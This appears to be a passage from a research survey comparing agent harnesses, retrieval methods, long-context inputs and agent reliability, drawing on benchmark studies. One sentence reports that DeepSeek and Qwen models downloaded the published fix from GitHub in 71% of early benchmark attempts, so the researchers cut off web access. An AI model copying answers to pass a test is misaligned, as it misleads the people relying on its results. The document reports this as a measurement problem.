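The choice between finished products makes a smaller difference. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, software and data tasks. For nine of the models, the average score was 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in the best harness than in the worst.

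Much of this gap comes from one harness, Nanobot, which came last with six of the ten models. Without it, the range for the three GPT-5.6 models falls from 5.0–6.6 points to about 3.

The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode but only 25.9 in Goose. In the Goose runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, nearly all to a file-reading tool, which OpenCode provides. The other models read text files in Goose through the command line, but Qwen often failed to adapt. Even after it recovered, it sometimes never wrote the plan the task required.

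Average scores can also hide differences in how often the work is complete. Yao and colleagues gave partial credit for finished parts of a task and full credit only when every part passed. GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores in Claude Code and Hermes differed by less than half a point, but it earned full credit on 23% of tasks in Claude Code and 32% in Hermes. In one task with GPT-5.6 Luna, Hermes failed to download a participant's valid declaration, recorded it as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. It later checked the files it had selected and found no problem, because the records were consistent with one another.

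Choosing a harness for each model helped, but by less than one might expect from the gaps between the best and worst harnesses. Yao and colleagues picked each model's harness using one set of tasks and tested the choices on another. Compared with using one good harness for every model, this raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed average scores by no more than 0.14 points.

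*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief that a model works best in its maker's harness. On 80 private tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Switching to deepagents changed each score by 1.25 points, raising Claude's and lowering GPT-5.5's.

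This does not prove the harnesses are equally good. The 95% interval for Opus runs from 10 points in favour of deepagents to 7.5 in favour of Anthropic's harness. The average also combines two large, opposite differences. Anthropic's harness scored 9 points lower on 61 tasks from real codebases and 24 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. Still, a company whose work resembles only one group should not rely on the average.

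Liu and Han give the best evidence that changing the harness has little effect, because they compared each change with a rerun of the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as a rerun with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%.

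On the larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han compared Claude Code, which sends the most text with each step, and mini-SWE-agent, which sends the least. Averaged over four models, the pass rates differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), which is equal for most purposes. For individual models, they could only rule out differences larger than about 5 points.

There were two exceptions, one unfavorable to OpenCode and one favorable. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer of the 445 tasks than the other two harnesses. Some of Qwen's replies exceeded the maximum length, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, does not prompt a model to continue when that happens. 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

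*PolyWorkBench* (2026) tests models on long tasks involving several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code but 69.8% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. GLM-5.1's success rate varied by no more than one point across those two harnesses and two others. A strong model can evidently do much worse in a harness designed for another company's models, although this doesn't always happen.

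### Harness against model

Some researchers conclude that the harness matters as much as the model. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effects of the two on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and estimates that choosing the best harness improves results about as much as choosing the best model. In the benchmark's public results, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with the mini-SWE-agent harness and 49.6% with Codex, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Hu and colleagues found that scores differed by 19.4 points between harnesses running the same model, and by 22.8 points between Claude models in the same harness.

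Leaderboards are weak evidence of how much the harness affects results, because teams submit at different times and after different amounts of tuning. The comparison also depends on which models and harnesses are listed. Adding one very poor harness would make harnesses seem more important without changing anything for a user who would never choose it. Liu and Han cite another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which five harnesses differed by 4.9 points and twelve models by 16.8. That comparison is closer to the choice most buyers face, though it too comes mostly from single runs.

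### Chance and the testing equipment

Repeated runs of an agent give different results, because the model samples its output and an early choice can change the steps that follow. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup, which is more than many advertised improvements.

Comparing many harnesses makes the problem worse. Suppose seven equally good harnesses each attempt 274 tasks once, and 13% of outcomes change from one run to the next, as on Liu and Han's hardest tasks. Each score then has a random error of about 1.5 points, and the highest of the seven will exceed the lowest by about 4 points on average. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance could account for much of a 5-point gap in their results, but not for Qwen's 39 points. Partial credit reduces the noise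 somewhat, and Nanobot's repeated last places are hard to explain by luck.

Even a statistically significant result can mislead. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a significant difference by the usual test. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. They would have reported an effect of the harness if they had made only the second run.

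The computers used for testing can also change the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic's engineers kept the Claude model and the harness fixed on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied the memory and processing power available to each task. Claude scored 6 points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest. Under strict limits, a brief peak in memory use could kill a task that was going well, and removing the limits cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 0.5%. Plenty of memory also let agents succeed with methods that would otherwise have crashed, such as installing large software packages.

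Internet access also matters because it lets models copy existing solutions. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

Grading rules can affect results more than the harness under test. Arjmandi stopped attempts at 20 minutes and graded whatever the agent had produced by then. Opus reached the limit in 32 of 160 attempts with deepagents, but in only one with Anthropic's harness, and 11 of the 32 unfinished attempts already contained a correct repair. An earlier plan for the study would have counted all unfinished attempts as failures, which would have lowered deepagents' score from 50% to about 43% and put Anthropic's harness nearly 6 points ahead. Both rules are defensible, since a user might value either a correct repair or an agent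 that stops when the work is done.

### Similar results at different prices

Liu and Han conclude that the choice of harness, the software around the model, mostly affects token use. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode. It solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cheapest and most expensive harnesses differed in cost by only 8%.

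An agent's input is expensive because the harness sends the instructions and the whole history again at every step. If the fixed part has P tokens, each step adds h tokens to the history, and the job takes n steps, then:

Total input = nP + h × n(n − 1)/2

The fixed instructions are 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, but mini-SWE-agent can still process more tokens overall because it takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it averaged 141 steps on hard tasks, compared with Claude Code's 104. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a round number invented for illustration, mini-SWE-agent processes 10.0 million tokens and Claude Code 7.1 million. This is because the total history processed over a task grows with the square of the number of steps. Liu and Han found that the lightest harness did use the most tokens with this model.

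Companies charge less for input that their computers have recently processed and cached (stored for reuse), but the discount varies widely. The supplier of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 29% of the full price for cached input, and the supplier of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges 3%.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With either model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task solved.

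Much of that factor of 40 probably comes from how the harnesses count tokens. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's figures work out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for a harness that loads a list of the project's files and has to resend the history. Vats and Golev used the total each harness reported, and they acknowledge that accounting differences may contribute. On Harness-Bench, with different tasks and models, Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000, a ratio of only 1.3.

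Arjmandi made a mistake of this kind and corrected it. Some software includes cached tokens in the input total, and some lists them separately. Arjmandi's program always added them to the total, so it counted them twice for deepagents. An earlier version of the study reported that with Opus, each solved task cost 2.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's harness, and that with GPT-5.5, it cost 1.8 times as much as in OpenAI's. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure is still uncertain because 58 attempts have no record of token use.

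Agents with the same pass rate can also fail in different ways. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode and OpenHands each solved 25 of Vats and Golev's 50 tasks. The study classified failures automatically and counted six of OpenHands' as plausible but wrong solutions, and none of OpenCode's. OpenHands failed another six tasks because it reached a 40-turn limit, which OpenCode did not have. A plausible wrong solution takes a developer more work to detect than a run that reached its turn limit.

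### Do better models need less harness?

If better models can remember, plan and recover from errors on their own, the harness should matter less with each generation. Yao and colleagues found some support for this in their ten models, where those with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). But even for the best model, the share of tasks with full credit remained sensitive to the harness.

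Hu and colleagues used leaderboard results for older Claude models to compare more complex harnesses with mini-SWE-agent. The last column below divides each gain by the share of tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed.

| Harness | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
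| "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 17% |

All the gains shrink as the models improve, partly because better models leave fewer failures to correct. For the harness listed as "Tools", the gain fell from 10.4 to 7.5 points between the two Sonnet models, while the share of failures removed hardly changed. For OpenHands, both the gain in points and the share of failures removed fell.

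Ramp, a company that sells expense-management software, compared current models in their own harnesses and in a generic one that offers only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reanalysed the results. GPT-6 Luna's success rate fell from 52.4% in its own harness to 42.6% in the generic one. The much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 went from 73.4% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 67.8% to 71.2%.

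Across 13 models, a general index of intelligence accounted for 30% of the variation in how many points they lost in the generic harness (p = 0.051). That is suggestive, but other differences between models must matter too. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder score nearly the same on the index (42 and 41), yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

Hu and colleagues' own experiments suggest that whether stronger models benefit less from a complex harness depends on the task. They compared OpenCode with the simpler mini-SWE-agent using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. On bug repairs, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The strongest DeepSeek model scored almost the same with both harnesses, at 34.3% and 33.7%. On ProgramBench the pattern reversed, and only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On the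 full benchmark, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5.

They then looked for the source of the improvement. Adding tools for reading and editing files to mini-SWE-agent raised scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Adding helper agents for studying the original program and testing the copy raised them by 5.9 and 4.5, while helpers with general roles such as "architecture design" lowered them. The useful helpers seemed to make exploration more even. Without helpers in mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max sometimes tried the original program only a few times before starting to write, and sometimes used up its budget on tiny experiments. In one case, an agent ran 133 experiments and its program passed 25% of the tests, but in a harness that combined all the components, it ran 43 experiments and its program passed 68%.

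These gains may overstate what today's users would see, because Hu and colleagues ran every model with its private reasoning turned off. Liu and Han tested the effect of that setting on a small Qwen model. Without reasoning, the model did 11 points worse in mini-SWE-agent but slightly better in Claude Code and OpenCode. Their test had only 45 tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, a model that can't plan privately would plausibly benefit more from a harness that helps it plan.

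A stronger model seems to get less from a complex harness on tasks it already handles well. On harder tasks, it may benefit from a harness that weaker models couldn't use. People also give models harder work as they improve, so a declining effect on any one benchmark doesn't establish that harnesses are becoming less important overall.

### Functions that move into training

A model may need less harness because its developers have trained it to do what the harness used to do. Early agents needed instructions to write out a plan before acting, and reasoning models now do this unprompted. Hu and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained recent models specifically on bug repair, which would help explain why a bare harness now works so well on that task. In that case, the work the harness did still matters as much as before, but the model now does it. Gu concedes that the model and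 the context constructor are the hardest of the six components to separate, since a better model can make up for a messier context.

Such training can also make the model more dependent on the harness. OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, which the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness lacks. Astra therefore scored 98.6% in conditions close to those of its training, and the 62.7% partly measures how well it performs without those features. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, far more than the same models did without that training. Such dependence could also explain why Terra lost so much in Ramp's generic harness and Muse Wonder so little, though nobody outside the companies knows how closely each model's training matched its own harness.

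These findings make it harder to divide credit between the model and the harness. If a company trains a model to summarise its own history, the improvement appears as a gain for the model when the rival harness also lets the model use that skill, and as a gain for the company's harness when it doesn't. The two companies' harnesses in Arjmandi's study may have shown no clear advantage because deepagents happened to supply everything the models had learned to rely on.

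Some functions cannot move into the model. However well developers train a model, it cannot open a file or run a test without other software. A permission check limits an agent only if it works regardless of what the model produces, so it has to stay outside the model. Pass rates barely reflect the value of such checks, because researchers run benchmarks in sealed environments where deleting the wrong file does no damage. Arjmandi switched off the companies' own approval and sandboxing layers so that every harness would work under the same restrictions. That made the comparison fairer, but it also removed some of the main reasons a business might choose a million-line harness over a hundred-line one.

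## Retrieval: supplying the model with outside information

A model's training data can't include a contract signed after training ended, and it leaves out most private documents. Retrieval supplies this missing information by searching a collection of text and adding the results to the model's input. It is useful for testing how much a system depends on the parts around the model, because researchers can check separately whether the search found the right text and whether the model used it.

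### One lookup or many

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant, "Can I work from Spain for a month?" The usual procedure, called retrieval-augmented generation, has four steps:

1. Split the documents. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the company's documents into chunks, often of a few hundred words.
2. Index the chunks. An embedding model, usually a small neural network, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
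3. Search. The same network turns the question into a vector. The software multiplies it with each chunk's vector, number by number, adds up the products to get a score, and keeps the k chunks that score highest.
4. Build the input. The harness places those chunks before the question, and the model answers.

BM25, an older method that doesn't use vectors, scores chunks by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It would easily find a page that mentions Spain, but it might miss a policy headed "Remote employment abroad".

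A fixed lookup searches once, using the question as written, while an agent can search repeatedly. The agent might read the policy, notice a reference to a list of approved countries, and then search for that list.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, compared the two approaches on a fictional company's records. They kept the questions and the relevant documents fixed and added other documents until the collection had grown from 1,144 to 511,959. Their agent could list folders, open files and search for an exact string. It did best on the smallest collections, but BM25 overtook it at around 10 million tokens. They then gave the agent BM25 as its search tool and tested all three methods on 150 questions:

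| Method | Score, smallest collection | Score, largest collection | Found a relevant document, largest | Tokens per question, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BM25 lookup | 81.3 | 54.8 | 72% | 5,800 |
| Agent searching files | 87.1 | 36.9 | 39% | 895,000 |
| Agent using BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 78% | 101,000 |

The file-searching agent searched badly, but when it found a relevant document in the largest collection, it scored 85.9, compared with 73.8 for the single lookup. Its string search returned at most 30 matching files, which is of little use when a word appears in thousands. A stronger model might choose better search terms, since all three methods used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and its reasoning turned off.

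### Does a bigger collection help?

An early paper, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch et al., 2021), introduced RETRO, a model that reads retrieved passages through extra attention layers. The models tested ranged from about 150 million to 7 billion parameters, and the databases from 4 billion to 1.7 trillion tokens. Retrieval helped about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters, and the benefit did not shrink as the models grew. With retrieval, a model of 7.5 billion parameters predicted most parts of the Pile better than Jurassic-1, which had 178 billion.

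Some of the gain from retrieval came from copying. On a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 21.5 without retrieval, 18.5 with Wikipedia as the database, and 3.2 with the full database, which partly overlapped with the test articles. But Borgeaud and colleagues also tested articles written or heavily edited after the database was complete, and retrieval still helped at every model size.

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, used the simpler four-step procedure with ordinary models. They varied the model, the amount of pretraining and the size of the datastore (the searchable collection), which reached 1.4 trillion tokens. With a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 beat the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval on two tests of factual recall, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.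 It did not match the larger model on MMLU or on medical exam questions, which need more reasoning.

Their results for the 7-billion model also show how much of the gain came from a small part of the datastore:

| Test | No retrieval | 2018 Wikipedia only | Full datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
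| Medical exam | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

Wikipedia made up less than 3% of the full datastore but supplied about two-thirds or more of the gain on every test. It supplied the entire gain on Natural Questions because the answers to that test come from Wikipedia.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, fitted a scaling law that includes the datastore. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and measured the penalty on the right answer:

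Loss with retrieval = loss without it − C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × ln(1 + ηR)

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, R is the number of tokens in the datastore, and the other constants come from the fit. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in a large datastore adds the same gain, so further improvement soon requires much more text. In the median case, a datastore with one token per parameter already gave 91% of the largest gain. A datastore that small would often lack the answer itself, so much of the benefit may have come from text on the same subject.

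Smaller and less-trained models gained more by this measure on seven of nine benchmarks, but larger and better-trained models usually gained more in multiple-choice accuracy. The two measures can differ because a retrieved passage may also make the wrong options more probable. When Singh and colleagues built the datastore from text already in the model's training data, retrieval still provided 72% to 92% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from supplying information that the models had been trained on but had not retained. The law's average error was 6% on held-out curves and 11% on model sizes left out of the fit, and nobody has tested it on anything close to a leading model.

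The review *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues that the case for replacing parameters with a datastore leaves out much of the cost. Shao and colleagues compared training compute, but a company also pays to store the datastore, search it, and process the longer input on every question.

The search component, or retriever, can also be scaled up. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) finds that a retriever's loss falls predictably as its size and the amount of distinct training data increase. In *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025), larger embedding models found more of the relevant passages, though the gains for ordinary ones shrank as they grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

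A bigger collection helps only if it adds something useful. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the extra documents were irrelevant, and BM25's score on the full set of 500 questions fell from 74.7 to 50.5. A company that adds its old email to the assistant's collection may add useful information but also irrelevant messages that make retrieval worse.

### Four ways to fail

When the retrieved text lacks the right passage, the model should say that it doesn't know, but related text can lead it to answer anyway. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. In the paper, a model labelled contexts as sufficient or insufficient with 93% accuracy on 115 hand-labelled examples. These labels help trace wrong answers, which come from the model when the context is sufficient and at least partly from the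 search or the collection when it isn't.

Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and 18.6% with it. Some of that drop is welcome because retrieval supplied many of the answers, but the models often invented an answer when the context was insufficient. They also answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, by guessing, by combining a partial clue with information from training, or from training alone. A harness that refused every question with insufficient context would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, which raised accuracy on the questions it answered by up to 10%.

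The passage may be in the collection, but the search doesn't find it. Embedding search has a geometric limit here. Suppose vectors have only two numbers and four documents sit around a circle. Whatever the question, the two closest documents are neighbours on the circle, so no question can return two documents on opposite sides. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version. For a search to be able to return every possible set of k documents out of n, the vectors need at least this many numbers:

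d ≥ ln(number of possible sets)/ln(1 + 1/γ)

Here γ is half the gap in score between the chosen documents and the rest. With a γ of 0.1 and a million documents, d must be at least 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 numbers. Real users will never ask for most of these sets, so the theorem alone doesn't show that ordinary searches fail.

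Weller and colleagues therefore built a simple test with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. They also failed on a version with only 46 documents, for which vectors of 12 numbers are enough in principle, so vector size can't be the whole explanation. BM25 was nearly perfect until the researchers replaced words in the small version with synonyms, which lowered its score by about 89%.

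A larger language model does not remove this limit, because it never receives the passages that the search missed. A larger model can help if the harness uses it in the search itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given all 46 documents at once, but no model can process half a million documents for every question.

Retrieval is harder when a question needs several facts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) searched 609 news articles for the facts needed to answer questions that each required two to four. The top ten chunks included at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. Splitting a document into chunks also separates the text from the document's title and author, so a search for what "Smith" found may miss the right paragraph in Smith's paper.

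A model can also fail to use a passage the search has found. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a specialised decision model were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the input, even with inputs of at most 16,000 tokens. When Banerjee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two relevant sentences, it cited the main one 65% of the time and the supporting one 21%.

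Finally, the retrieved passage can be wrong. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency deliberately allows for this, so an outdated travel policy counts as sufficient if it supports a confident answer. Teaching models to rely more on the text would help when they ignore correct passages but hurt when the passage is wrong. When Banerjee and colleagues planted a sentence that contradicted common knowledge, GLM-5.2's accuracy at following the text fell from 79% to 72%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. Their test counts departing from the text as a failure, but doing so would be useful if the document were mistaken.

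The rates of finding and using a passage multiply. If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time and the model uses it correctly 95% of the time, answers that depend on it are right 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time. A perfect model would raise that to only 90%. If a question needs three passages and the search finds each one independently 90% of the time, it finds all three 73% of the time, so even a perfect model would be right only 73% of the time.

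Overall accuracy can exceed the limit because some answers don't depend on the passage. If the model gets 40% of questions right when the search fails, the total in the first example rises from 85.5% to 89.5%. Banerjee and colleagues saw a much larger effect. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 got 60% right from the top ten chunks, although the search typically found every fact for only 19% of questions. Answers that don't depend on the passage may be correct, but the user can't verify them from the retrieved text.

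### Putting everything in the input

The largest context windows hold about a million tokens, more than *War and Peace*. If all the documents fit, the harness can skip the search and give the model everything. This can work for a legal case file or a small codebase, but not for a collection like Wang and colleagues' largest, which would fill about 600 such windows.

Accuracy usually falls as the input grows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models and found a median drop of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, much of it from invented answers. One model showed no drop. *ATLAS* (2026) found that most models declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens. Between 128,000 and a million tokens, some lost only 5 to 15 more points, while GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 5.8. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, but its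 context window holds 200,000, so the longer inputs may not have fit.

Newer models still have the problem on harder tasks. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, and found that they got worse at tracking changing facts and learning patterns as inputs grew longer. Task difficulty also matters. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well on several easy tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed when the tasks became harder.

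The most direct comparison favours searching. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested two models on seven benchmarks with long inputs, supplying each input either whole or as files that the model could read selectively. Selective reading changed Claude Opus 4.5's scores by between −0.4 and +40.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9. Some inputs were too long for Opus's window, which probably inflates its largest gains, but GPT-5.6 Sol's window holds about a million tokens. By their estimate, selective reading also cut costs by a factor of at least four.

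In other comparisons, models did better with the whole input. Banerjee and colleagues gave five models either 11 research papers in full or three paragraphs retrieved from them by a single search, and all five did better with the full papers. The margin was only 0.05 to 0.13 on 38 questions, or about two to five answers. The retrieval method was also weaker than that of Belcak and colleagues, who let their models search repeatedly. But *LongR* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason over full inputs also beat repeated search, on one of the benchmarks that Belcak and colleagues used. Which method works better may depend largely on whether a model has learned to search well or to read long inputs well.

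Whether retrieval or full input works better also depends on the kind of question. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) reports that, in an earlier benchmark, models did better on reasoning and comparison when given the full input, but with retrieval they more reliably refused questions that the documents couldn't answer.

The choice may become less sharp if networks learn to search internally. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that attends only to selected parts of a very large memory. Its score on a question-answering test fell by 8.8% as the memory grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million. This resembles retrieval inside the network and could remove the need for a separate index in many products. But the model would still give the employee the wrong answer about Spain if its memory held only last year's policy.

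## Reliability over long tasks and across several agents

Suppose two systems each score 50% on a set of 100 tasks. The erratic system has an even chance of solving any task on any run. The steady system solves the same 50 tasks every time and never solves the others. A benchmark that runs each task once gives them the same score, but five runs separate them:

| System | Success in one run | At least one success in five runs | Five successes in five runs |
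|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Pass@5 measures capability, as at least one success in five attempts, and pass^5 measures reliability, as success in all five. If a system is consistent, a user can learn which jobs it does well and hand those over with little checking. If it is erratic, the user has to check everything, though repeated attempts can help if a program can recognise a good one.

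Real models fall between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 solved about a third of them in every run, failed another third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How errors accumulate

If a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one error ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability p^n. The longest job that a system completes with probability s therefore has this many steps:

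n = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Longest job at 50% success | Longest job at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it makes the longest feasible job ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. To go from 8 steps to 16 at 50% success, a model must raise its step accuracy from 91.7% to 95.8%. The next doubling requires 97.9%, and the one after that 98.9%. Each doubling takes about half the gain in accuracy that the previous one did. Time horizons can therefore grow quickly while gains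 on single steps shrink, though the arithmetic doesn't show that these gains cause the growth.

A checker can have the same effect as a better model. Suppose it examines every step of a 100-step job and repairs nine errors in ten. If the model makes errors on 1% of steps, the checker reduces that to 0.1% and raises the job's chance of success from 37% to 90%. But if the checker also spoils one correct step in 200, the chance rises to only 55%.

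### When one step affects another

Errors often come in clusters because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose step accuracy still averages 99%, but it is 98% on half the jobs and 100% on the other half. Success over 100 steps then averages 57% instead of 37%. But clustering makes retries less useful. If errors are independent, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success from 37% to 60%. With clustered errors, it raises it from 57% to only 62%. A checker is also less useful if it tends to make the same errors as the model. A model that misreads a date format while doing the work will probably misread it again while checking.

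Many errors also do no lasting damage. A coding agent that breaks a test gets an error message and can try again, so it can tolerate a high error rate as long as it detects its mistakes and can undo them. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account, however, may be unable to reverse it.

One error can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning. All but the smallest in each family did the first step almost perfectly, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within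 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns for a mistake to become that likely.

Accuracy fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the input had grown long, while models with more than 200 billion parameters hardly declined. Adding errors to the history lowered the accuracy of the large models as well. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It makes sense for a network trained to continue text, since a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more of them.

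Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, and stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Deleting earlier turns from the input, which a harness can do, also helped models that did not reason. But in the ARC-AGI-3 games, a harness that discarded the model's reasoning greatly hurt its performance. A good harness therefore has to keep what the agent has learned and drop its mistakes, which is difficult if nothing has identified them.

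Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, these results would correspond to accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step. GPT-5's accuracy per step would then be less than 0.2 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although it can handle about 18 times as many steps.

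This task is artificial, and an ordinary program would add the numbers without error. The scoring also gives no credit to a model that corrects itself later. Sinha and colleagues did find self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, but they warn that their results describe the models of 2025, not a permanent property of transformers.

### Measuring reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers must show how a system fails as well as how often. They divide reliability into four dimensions and propose twelve measures, including these:

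| Dimension | Question | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | The average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
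| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | One minus the rate of violations times their average severity |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made some tool calls fail.

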